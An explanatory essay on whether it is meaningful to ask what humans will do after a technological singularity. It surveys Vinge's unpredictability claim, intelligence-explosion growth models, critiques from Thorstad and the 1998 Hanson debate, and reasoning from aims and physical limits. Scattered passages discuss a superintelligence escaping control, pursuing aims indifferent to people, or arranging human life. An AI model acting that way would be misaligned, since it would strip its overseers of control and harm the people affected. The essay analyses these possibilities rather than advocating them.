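# Is It Meaningful to Ask What Humans Will Do After a Technological Singularity?

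## What is a singularity, and what is being asked about the time after it?

A technological singularity, or the Singularity, is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence arises and drives further change. The name comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which an equation stops giving usable values, as the equations of gravity do at the centre of a black hole. Most accounts of the Singularity involve a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. It could be a computer, a person altered by technology, or many people and machines working as one. Some writers conclude that it makes no sense to ask what humans will do afterwards, though their reasons and their definitions of "Singularity" differ considerably.

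### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have used the word "singularity" when discussing technological progress. In 1958, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how accelerating technological progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes this recollection in *Technological Singularity* (1993) and adds that von Neumann was apparently thinking of ordinary progress, not of creating superhuman minds.

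I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, added superhuman minds to the idea. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The result would "unquestionably" be what he called an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

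Vinge gave the Singularity its present meaning, in a talk at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. He saw four routes to intelligence greater than human:

- engineers build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- the links between computers and people become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
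- biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The first three routes depend on better hardware. Because hardware had improved steadily for decades, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the time afterwards the Posthuman era. A posthuman is usually understood as a being descended from or made by humans whose abilities far exceed theirs. The route matters for any question about humans, because people remain separate from the new intelligence only on the first route and become part of it, or become it themselves, on the other three.

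Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularized the idea. He expects machines to reach the human level by 2029, and LessWrong, a forum where people discuss reasoning and AI, gives 2045 as his date for the Singularity. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil also claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty, which does not seem to have happened. In 2024 he forecast that by 2029 a diligent person would get back a full year of life expectancy for every year lived.

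### Three schools, and only one that rules out prediction

Vinge and Kurzweil disagree about how much anyone can foresee. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, clarified the disagreement in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by distinguishing three schools of thought that all use the word "singularity". Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

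| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ from the present in kind | Knowing what a superhuman mind would do takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
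| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than human can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence follows quickly | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. A forecaster who extends today's computing trends to 2099 has to deny both that superhuman minds make the future unpredictable and that progress speeds up sharply once such minds exist.

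One cell of that table contains the unpredictability claim, the view that nothing useful can be known beforehand about the world after a singularity. Kurzweil does not hold it, since he has told people that they will be funnier, better at music and able to live as long as they like. Good did not hold it either, since in his proviso about docility he said what would decide how things go afterwards. Yudkowsky grants that Vinge's meaning of the term is the original one, which gives some historical support to people who build unpredictability into the definition. But Vinge himself wrote that for him superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity. He infers unpredictability from it, so one can accept the premise and question the inference.

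### What the question takes for granted

"What will humans do after the Singularity?" assumes more than an ordinary question about the future, such as what people will do after the next election. Asking a lifelong non-smoker when she gave up cigarettes gets no good answer because the question presupposes something false. The question about humans after the Singularity presupposes at least four things.

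1. People living now can know something about that time. The unpredictability claim is the denial of this.
2. There will be humans. Vinge lists physical extinction among the possible outcomes, and the philosopher David Chalmers counts it as one of four. Humans could also disappear more gently, by turning into posthumans, and then it is partly a matter of definition whether anyone is left for the question to be about.
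3. What humans choose will affect events. People might survive in comfort while machines settle everything of consequence.
4. The choices will matter to the people who make them. Someone whose every project a machine could finish better and sooner might see no reason to start.

Most of these can fail on their own. People might know that humans will survive but be powerless, or humans might keep control of everything and be bored. The only firm dependence is that of the third and fourth on the second, because people must exist to choose anything.

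The first presupposition also differs from the other three because it concerns what people can know today, while they concern the world after the Singularity. If nothing can be known about that world, then nobody knows that humans will be extinct, powerless or without purpose. A sceptic therefore cannot consistently deny all four presuppositions, for example by claiming both that the future is unknowable and that there will be no humans in it.

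The word "meaningful" is also ambiguous. People who call a question meaningless may mean that nobody can answer it or that it is not worth asking, and they switch between the two without noticing. We could find out how many commas there are in a telephone directory, but the question is hardly worth asking. Nobody can know whether a newborn child will be happy at forty, yet the parents are right to think about it, because doing so affects their decisions about schools, money and where to live. Partial answers help them, and so does a list of things that could go wrong.

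The four presuppositions bear on these two senses differently. If the first fails, the question is unanswerable but may still be worth asking. If the second fails, the answer is that humans will do nothing, and people who could still prevent that outcome would have a very strong reason to ask. If the third fails, one can still describe what humans do all day, just as one can describe the life of a pensioner with no say in public affairs. The fourth concerns the worth of the choices people make after the singularity, and someone could think those choices pointless and still find it worth asking now how to avoid such a life.

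### Will there be a singularity at all?

All of this assumes that a singularity happens. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that defenders of the hypothesis have never properly supported the growth they assume. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level. But he questions the claim that self-improving machines would then rapidly become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

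The speed required is easy to underrate. Under exponential growth a quantity rises by the same percentage every year. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years it would need twenty. Defenders of an explosion therefore tend to assume hyperbolic growth, where the percentage itself goes up as the quantity goes up. In the simplest case the rate of change of intelligence I is

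dI/dt = kI²,

with k a constant. Starting from I₀, the solution is I(t) = I₀ / (1 − kI₀t), which becomes infinite at the finite time t = 1/(kI₀). That is a singularity in the mathematician's sense. Thorstad cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. He also cites a warning from history: in 1960 a well-known model of world population, fitted to the same kind of curve, had the number of people reaching infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect it to flatten out at around 11 billion by 2100.

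Thorstad thinks claims this large need correspondingly strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow instead. The main one is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, from 1971 to 2014 only by spending much more and hiring many more researchers as their research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad thinks better researchers would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out regardless of who is looking for them.

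Bottlenecks are another reason to doubt that a singularity will happen. If engineers cannot speed up one-tenth of a process, the whole process can run at most ten times faster, however much they speed up the rest. There are physical limits too. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly produces more heat than the circuit can withstand. Exponential growth in computing power has also so far produced only roughly linear gains on the tasks where researchers have compared the two, including chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

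In the best reply, *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), Kirk-Giannini and Davidson concede some of this and separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, has much better arguments for it and avoids most of the objections. They also defend the strong version, using evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when growth speeds up.

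Why falling research productivity does not settle the matter is clearest in the notation of Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, Ȧ the rate at which researchers improve it, and C the capability of the resulting systems. An elasticity ε measures the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Progress in A accelerates without any extra people or chips when

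ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The first term is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. Thorstad in effect argues that this term is below one, because ideas get harder to find, and Cunningham and colleagues agree that it is well below one in industries from farming to semiconductors. The second term is the loop that Good described, in which better algorithms make more capable machines and more capable machines find better algorithms. To use invented numbers, if the first term is 0.6 and the loop adds 0.5, the sum is 1.1 and progress accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find. If the loop adds only 0.3, the sum is 0.9, progress slows down, and Good was wrong to write "unquestionably". *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for an economy with many sectors, where automating research offsets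 diminishing returns and also lets discoveries in one sector raise the productivity of research in others.

The dispute is therefore about the size of the loop, which depends partly on how much a copied researcher adds. A commenter on the draft by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson objected that running two copies of an AI system is not like hiring two people, since the copies share the same training and blind spots. One author replied with a thought experiment in which a machine can duplicate a gifted engineer named Ava. A company that keeps hiring people has to take on less and less talented ones, while every new Ava is as good as the first. The commenter accepted this for a few copies but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to be brittle, and neither had data that would settle the question.

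Thorstad's case seems strong against a thousandfold leap in months. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* also finds the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but holds it credible that self-improvement could change what AI systems can do in a short time. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, notes that in finite natural systems friction usually bends runaway growth into an S-shaped curve long before it reaches infinity, and that nobody knows where the bend will come for AI research. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests it could come from the physical time that every round of improvement takes, since the runaway would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the rounds.

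Still, the question of what humans will do afterward would arise whether machines took thirty years or a weekend to overtake people at every kind of research. Thorstad's arguments concern how abrupt the change would be and how far it would go. He does not try to show that machines will stay below the human level.

As of November 2026, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building AI systems, under human direction. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calculated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. It worked fully on its own in none of the areas measured. At OpenAI, the estimated success rate of AI agents on research tasks of two to four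 hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). OpenAI cautions that the rise may only reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over, and its staff still credited people with most of the central ideas. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributed about 80 percent of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the most useful evidence. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if a one-point gain on a combined index of AI capability made AI research at least 15 percent more productive.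 Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, and they think the figure has been rising. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveys the experiments and finds none that establishes reliably accelerating self-improvement.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the Singularity had already arrived. It has not under the definition at the start of this section, because people still set the direction of the research. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judges that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, which is a practical reason to ask about the time after it before anyone is sure it is coming.

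## Does superhuman intelligence make the future unknowable?

The unpredictability claim grew out of a problem in writing science fiction. Vinge wrote in 1993 that writers who tried to work out in detail where technology was heading had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now careful extrapolation led them to the unknowable within decades. Elsewhere he went further, saying that things are "completely unknowable" after people make machines smarter than any human. If he was right, nobody today can say anything useful about what humans will do then.

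### Vinge's argument

Vinge never set his argument out step by step, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Technology will create minds more intelligent than any human.
2. Those minds will then drive most further change.
3. The most important of them will differ from human minds in kind, and not only in speed.
4. A mind cannot understand one that is superior to it in kind, just as animals cannot understand people.
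5. Nobody can foresee a world without understanding the minds that drive change in it.
6. So people living now cannot foresee the world after the Singularity.

Even if such minds arrive and take over most of the work of changing the world, the conclusion still depends on the claims about difference in kind, animals, and what foresight requires.

Vinge calls a mind "weakly superhuman" if it is like a human mind but faster. He asks readers to imagine being locked in their own homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. For every 32 seconds that passed for the masters, the prisoner would have a year to plan, and would almost certainly find a way out. Vinge guesses that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks would feel like 57,000 years to it.

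A mind of this sort would be formidable but not especially mysterious. If it started as a copy of a person, it would want things that people want and make mistakes that people make. We couldn't foresee its inventions in detail, but we can't do that for ordinary inventors either, because describing a future machine well enough to build it would mean inventing it.

Vinge's argument depends on "strong superhumanity", which means a different kind of mind from ours. He imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubts that even a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. By analogy, a strongly superhuman mind would have thoughts that no human could reach by thinking for longer. He expects such minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem.

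The comparison with animals also supports Vinge's view that change would be fast. Natural selection tests a new design by letting creatures live or die, while humans can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such tests faster still would leave us about as far behind as we left the other animals. The comparison is suggestive, but it extrapolates from a single case, since only one species on Earth has made that leap. Vinge admits that he has "only analogies" for what would happen a month or two after the singularity.

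He also doesn't hold to this conclusion in his own essay. He says thinking about strong superhumanity gives us our best guesses about the world after the Singularity, so he must think some guesses are better than others. He also says people are free to set the initial conditions and so make some bad outcomes less likely. He compares this to starting an avalanche and concedes that the right nudge may not be clear. But if nothing could be known about the results, people would have no reason to choose one nudge over another.

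### Thirteen critics and a goldfish

The most thorough examination of Vinge's argument took place in 1998. The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to criticize the idea properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on it, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians email list, which attracted enthusiasts for radical technology. Vinge said in his reply that he was used to people doubting that machines could ever match humans. These commentators mostly accepted that machines could, and instead disputed his claim that the future would be unknowable.

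Bostrom began by separating three ideas that people had combined in the word "singularity". "Verticality" means progress so fast that its curve looks almost vertical. "Superintelligence" means that minds smarter than humans come to exist. "Unpredictability" means that we know little about the world afterwards and cannot learn more. He accepted that Vinge might be right about the first two and wrong about the last. He also thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition, since this tended to create a "mental block".

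He then pointed out what the claim would cost anyone who believed it. Suppose that people can take either step *a* or step *b* before the Singularity. Let u(o) be how good an outcome o would be, and let P(o | a) be the probability of that outcome if they take step *a*. The difference in expected value between the two steps is

Σ [P(o | a) − P(o | b)] u(o),

added up over all the outcomes. Someone who knows nothing about how present actions affect later outcomes has no grounds for giving o a different probability under *a* than under *b*. Every bracket is then zero, and so is the sum. Such a person has no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because as far as they can tell every attempt is as good as every other.

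This shows that nobody can consistently hold the unpredictability claim at full strength while recommending ways to steer the Singularity, as Vinge did. The claim could still be true, even if it is depressing. Someone who believes it might want to postpone the Singularity because the present is tolerable and the alternative is a complete gamble. That is a reason to avoid the Singularity, but it doesn't help anyone choose between versions of it.

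Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, he thought we could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behavior. He also thought the values of the people who built the first superintelligence would probably shape everything afterwards, an idea he called the track hypothesis. People can dispute these predictions with reasons, which would be impossible if the future after a singularity were completely unknowable.

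He also distinguished predicting a future from imagining what it would be like to live in it. We might know that future beings will have extremely pleasant experiences without any idea how those experiences feel. Posthumans could be as far beyond us in this sense as we are beyond goldfish, and we could still predict much of what they do.

Vinge had said that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson replied that this comparison treats intelligence as a ladder on which each creature can see only the rungs below it. He thought that understanding depends mainly on whether a mind can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds in general. Goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans have sciences of mind and a general language that can express a huge range of claims. Even quite stupid computer programs can handle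 almost anything explained to them in enough detail. Hanson therefore expected people to be able to understand the general nature of many minds more capable than their own. He added that groups already understand and manage things too complex for any one member.

Another commentator, Damien Sullivan, made a similar case from the theory of computation. A universal computer can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A new processor is much faster than an old one, but the gap between them matters less than the gap between any computer and a wristwatch, which can't be programmed. Sullivan thought humans had already crossed to the computer side of that second gap, and he saw no evidence of another like it above us.

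That claim depends heavily on the condition "given enough time and memory." A person could in principle follow a billion-page proof one line at a time, but would die before finishing it. If a machine acts on such a proof today, the fact that someone with unlimited time could check it is little help.

Hanson's argument also doesn't show that we can predict anything about posthumans before they exist. He saw little reason to think that new concepts of mind could not be explained to us, but we can understand an explanation of something we could not have predicted. A medieval monk could have learned how a telephone works from a good teacher, yet no monk predicted the telephone. Hanson does seem to have refuted the goldfish comparison, since people can at least form and compare hypotheses about smarter minds, though this doesn't show that the hypotheses are any good.

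### How much knowledge counts as prediction?

Nielsen, a physicist, thought that much of the disagreement came from defining "predictable" too strictly. Few predictions are as close to certain as tomorrow's sunrise. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody knew that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people could say it was very likely. For Nielsen, predicting only requires judging some possible futures more likely than others. He thought it ridiculous to claim that people could not do even that for a world full of dominant machines, although he also doubted that the machines would dominate.

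His method was to rule out things that even a superintelligence could not do. Under special relativity, a faster-than-light signal could carry a message back in time, and physicists have strong reasons to think such signals are impossible. In 1982, researchers found that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states. This follows from facts known since the 1920s, so existing theories may imply other limits that nobody has noticed. Computer scientists have also proved that no ordinary computer can efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. Nielsen said the proof covered quantum computers too, but nobody has yet proved that.

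AI Impacts, a research group, gives another example of a limit that greater intelligence would not remove. Uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's round bumpers. After twelve bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, which turns an error the size of an atom into one the size of a bumper. Since no one can measure the ball's position more finely than the size of an atom, no mind can predict where it will go after about twelve bounces.

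These limits refute the claim that we can know nothing at all, but we can learn little from them about human life. We can't infer from the speed of light, for example, whether people will have jobs, children or a government after the Singularity. Nielsen conceded that such constraints were arguably not the interesting ones, and he was unsure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions, which are already hard to forecast.

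His definition does show something odd about total ignorance, though. Someone who divides the future into "humans survive" and "humans die out" and gives each case the same probability puts the chance of survival at one-half. If they split survival into comfort, servitude and merging with machines, and again give every case the same probability, the chance of survival rises to three-quarters. Nobody can treat all possible futures as equally likely without first deciding how to count them, so a person who claims to know nothing about the Singularity probably does have some opinions about it.

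In the open discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney returned to the comparison with animals, using insects. Insects probably don't understand anything, he wrote, so it is unfair to complain that they don't understand us. But they have a working model of the world built into their instincts. A butterfly finds flowers and avoids large animals, including humans, some of whom try to catch it. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches live off people successfully without knowing what a person is. By analogy, we might predict the parts of posthuman behaviour that matter to us without understanding the thoughts behind it.

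But Finney's insects did well. The dodo also had instincts about large animals, yet sailors on Mauritius could walk up to it and kill it. Cockroaches inherited their instincts from ancestors that survived, while less fortunate species disappeared. Humans have never lived alongside posthumans, so nothing has yet eliminated our bad guesses about them. Unlike insects, though, we can think about the problem before we face it.

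### When people use the claim to stop a conversation

Several of the critics worried less about whether the unpredictability claim was true than about how people used it. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish writer on future technology, distinguished three pictures of the Singularity, which another commentator, Damien Broderick, passed on:

- a "transcension", in which people change into something completely different and unknowable;
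- an inflexion point, at which progress stops speeding up and begins to slow;
- a prediction horizon, the date after which things become too strange for us to follow.

Sandberg thought the transcension was the most dangerous picture because it is so overwhelming. Discussions of it often end when somebody says that nothing can be predicted after the Singularity, as a religious believer might say "It is the Will of God". He thought this also made people feel helpless. Hanson agreed, complained that many of Vinge's fans scolded others for even trying to analyse the subject, and asked Vinge to rebuke them.

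Bostrom had made this complaint a year earlier in *Re: Black Goo*, a message to a mailing list. He suggested calling the unpredictable version "the horizon", so that people would be less likely to use it as an excuse for closing their minds. He also reported that Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had given a similar warning in an after-dinner speech. Kurzweil later read the metaphor in the milder way too. Light cannot escape from inside a black hole's event horizon, but Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, wrote that seeing past the historical horizon is "difficult rather than impossible".

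One commentator, Yudkowsky, did reject the report's question outright. At eighteen or nineteen, when he was a fierce advocate of the Singularity, he considered what life would be like afterwards and replied "Mu", a word used in Zen Buddhism to reject a question instead of answering it. He argued that people who imagine such a life unknowingly import assumptions from their own world. These assumptions ultimately rest on evolution, the everyday laws of physics and the strategies of mortal creatures, and he expected none of them to survive. To argue properly about life after the Singularity, he thought, one would have to be able to program the argument into a machine that shared no human assumptions.

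This is good advice about hidden assumptions, but it doesn't justify refusing to consider the question. In the same piece, Yudkowsky said he was fairly sure that the Singularity would be good, because superintelligent beings would be better than we are at working out what is good and acting on it. That is a very optimistic prediction about their behaviour, and if he could make it, other people could question it.

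### What Vinge kept and what he gave up

The mild version of Vinge's position is that the creation of superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He still thought this version very credible. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human-level mind could understand higher ones at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found the more level-headed view increasingly plausible.

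He even described a superhuman that we could imagine fairly well. Most of what goes on in a human mind happens outside awareness, and the self-aware part may be quite small. A superhuman might have a self-aware part no deeper than ours that made decisions on the advice of a vast unconscious system, so it would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. This possibility undermines the claim that the most important new minds must be entirely different in kind from ours, because the part making the decisions might not be alien even though the unconscious system would be.

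Vinge said that he liked to speculate about superhumans, and that in a slow transition it would be "a matter of life and death" to do so. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, added that his two statements left the form of the posthuman world completely open, and he welcomed speculation about it, though he joked that he had no business joining in. He thought a very sudden takeoff was the most likely outcome. The next most likely, in his view, was no Singularity at all, because engineers would never learn to manage such complicated software.

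Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims*, was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and thought their remaining disagreement was about dates. Most thoughtful people would agree that any descendants we have in a billion years may be very hard for us to picture. Vinge's radical claim was that the same amount of change might happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson could not find an argument for that speed. After another exchange he gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle" and complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans.

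Hanson's exasperation is understandable, but this was still progress. "Less understandable than past advances" comes in degrees, and a question can still be worth asking when its answer is harder to find than usual. The milder claim also fits ordinary experience, in which forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach and the faster things change. Hanson himself pictured a fog of possibilities, with no sharp line where vision stops.

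Michael Lorrey, a list member, gave another reason to expect that the future will look unknowable past some point. He argued that the limit of what we can foresee moves forward as we do. People nearer the Singularity will have better tools and perhaps better minds, so they will see further ahead than we can, and the limit will always seem to lie ahead of them. Vinge accepted this for anyone who becomes greater than human, though he doubted whether they would still be the same person. For people who stay as they are, the limit may well stop moving.

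### Predicting the result without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky later made what may be the best argument against his own "Mu". In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines visiting a distant city where a local friend drives him to the airport. He doesn't know the streets, so he can't predict which way the friend will go at each junction. Yet before he gets into the car, he can confidently predict that they will arrive at the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived somewhere else and took completely different turns.

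The same thing happens in chess, where it can be measured. Chess players use the Elo system, which gives each player a rating and estimates results from the difference between two ratings. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one-half and a loss as 0. When D is 400, the power of ten is 10⁻¹, or 0.1, and E is 1/1.1, which is about 0.91. When D is 800, E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

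| Rating lead (D) | Expected score per game (E) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 58 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

The figure of 58 is the lead that would match the most famous result in computer chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*. Deep Blue won 58 percent of the points, and a player with a lead that small often loses. Against a beginner, the same machine would have won almost every game.

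So a spectator can become surer of the result as the gap in ability grows, even though a much weaker player cannot predict every move. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety, points out that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Vinge was therefore right about the steps that a superior mind would take, but at least the strong version of his claim wrongly assumes that we cannot predict the result if we cannot predict the steps. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* still names the idea after him, and calls this mixture of doubt about the next move and confidence about the final outcome "Vingean uncertainty". A separate LessWrong entry, *Vingean uncertainty*, rejects the view that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves.

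Predicting what a world will be like doesn't require understanding the minds that drive change in it. An airline passenger can know where the plane will land without understanding the pilot's every adjustment. An outcome can be predictable even where no mind is involved. Nobody can predict a pinball's path after a dozen bounces, but the ball will eventually roll to the bottom of the table.

There is a large catch, though. In all these cases we know what the result is supposed to be. Yudkowsky can predict the end of a Kasparov game because he knows that Kasparov is trying to win and is strong enough to do it. Suppose instead that a stranger sits down at the board, 800 points stronger than his opponent, and we don't know whether he wants to win or to lose. Let p be the probability that he wants to win, and assume that he would be just as reliable at losing. His expected score is then

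0.99p + 0.01(1 − p).

If p is one-half, this comes to 0.5, the same as for two players of equal strength, so his rating no longer helps us predict the score. We still know the result will be lopsided, because he is strong enough to almost always win or almost always lose, but we don't know which.

The same would be true of a superintelligence. If we knew that it wanted people to be healthy, we could predict that they would be healthy without understanding the medicine it used. If we knew only that it was extremely capable, we could predict little except that it would get what it wanted. Our ability to predict the future therefore depends far more on what we can know about its aims than on whether we could follow its thoughts.

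Even if we know a superintelligence's aim, the world is harder to predict than chess. There may be many powerful minds that want different things, and if two of them are equally strong, the formula puts the expected score back at one-half. It can also be hard to work out what an aim requires. Bostrom pointed out that someone might know that a superintelligence wanted to maximize pleasure without knowing what arrangement of matter would do it. And unlike chess, with its fixed rules, the real world leaves room for options that no human has thought of. Arbital notes that even a machine less competent than we are could surprise us, because it might search among possibilities that people handle badly.

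Questions about humans are harder still, because the aims of superintelligent machines may not concern us. A chess spectator who knows that White will win usually can't say which of White's pawns will still be on the board at the end. Similarly, we might correctly predict that machines will build a vast number of power stations without knowing whether they will leave room for towns. If we know what someone is aiming for, we can predict the outcomes they care about, but we can predict the side effects only if we also know how those come about.

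### Are people easier to imagine than machines?

In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, the writer David Chapman (2026) considers a future in which superintelligence averts disaster and things go surprisingly well. He accepts Vinge's wall for the machines, saying that by definition we cannot imagine what they might do. But he thinks "We can still imagine what *we* might do", because if we survive and remain human, we won't be very different, however incomprehensible the rest of the world becomes.

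He concedes too much about the machines. The definition of a superintelligence doesn't rule out imagining what it might do, and the chess example shows that we can sometimes predict what it will achieve. But his main point is good, and it came up surprisingly seldom in 1998, when the commentators argued at length about whether humans could understand posthumans. If the question is what humans will do, much of what we need to know is about humans, and we already know a great deal about them.

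The obvious objection is that what people do depends on their surroundings as well as their nature. People fifteen thousand years ago were biologically very much like us, but our daily lives would be almost unrecognizable to them. Someone who understood them perfectly but knew nothing about farming, writing or electricity would not have predicted that their descendants would work as tax accountants, live as monks or spend their teenage years watching strangers play video games.

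However, the same observer could have correctly predicted that people would still eat together, fall in love, quarrel about status, bring up children, tell stories and grieve for their dead. Chapman's argument works well for broad predictions like these but badly for the details of a typical day. It is strongest for activities found in every kind of society, since those have already survived large changes in surroundings, and weakest for anything that depends on a particular economy or technology.

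Chapman accepts part of this. He says that different things will be meaningful in a different world, and that this happens all the time in our own, where people forget great public quarrels within a few years and find new things to care about. He offers this as reassurance that meaning won't run out. It also limits what we can foresee, because we can expect people to care about something, but if it is new, we can't say now what it will be.

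Human behavior would be harder still to predict if machines designed people's surroundings. Knowing how wild elephants live is not enough to predict what an elephant will do in a circus. The trainer decides most of it, within limits set by the elephant's nature, so it may stand on a stool but will never climb a rope. Similarly, if superintelligent machines arranged human life to make people behave in a certain way, we would need to know the machines' aims to predict human behavior, and we would face the same difficulty as in predicting the machines themselves.

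How far we can imagine human life after the Singularity therefore depends partly on who arranges it. If the machines mostly leave people to organize their own affairs, history, psychology and ordinary self-knowledge are useful guides, even if nobody understands how the power stations work. If the machines take charge of everything, people would be like inmates of a prison whose rules we have never seen. Assuming human nature hadn't changed, we would know that they get hungry, lonely and bored, but not what their daily routine is.

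## How can anyone reason about a future so hard to predict?

People who try to say something definite about what follows a singularity mostly look for facts that would hold whatever the new minds were thinking. Even a superintelligence has to obey the laws of physics. It may have to compete with other minds for energy or work, and it will presumably pursue whatever it values. Each of these supports a different way of reasoning about the future, and each way fails in different circumstances.

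### What physics rules out

Nielsen used his method of ruling things out to argue against what he called the Defeatist Hypothesis, the view that prediction is pointless because machines will soon do anything the laws of physics allow. He replied that even someone who accepted that premise would have to work out what the laws allow.

*Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* gives three limits on any machine that handles information:

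- It cannot send a signal faster than light.
- When it erases a bit (a single 0 or 1) at temperature T, it must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant.
- With an amount of energy E available, it can perform at most 4E/h operations per second, where h is Planck's constant.

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, erasing a bit releases at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A one-watt machine could therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits a second.

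Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* applies the energy limit to an "ultimate laptop" that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre. If it could use all the energy in its mass, it could perform about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the work among many processors would not raise the total, because each would get a smaller share of the energy. The laptop's memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees. Even if it made only one error in every ten billion operations, clearing those errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. Lloyd cautions that engineers may never get near such limits. A less extreme computer that stored one bit on each atomic nucleus might still perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

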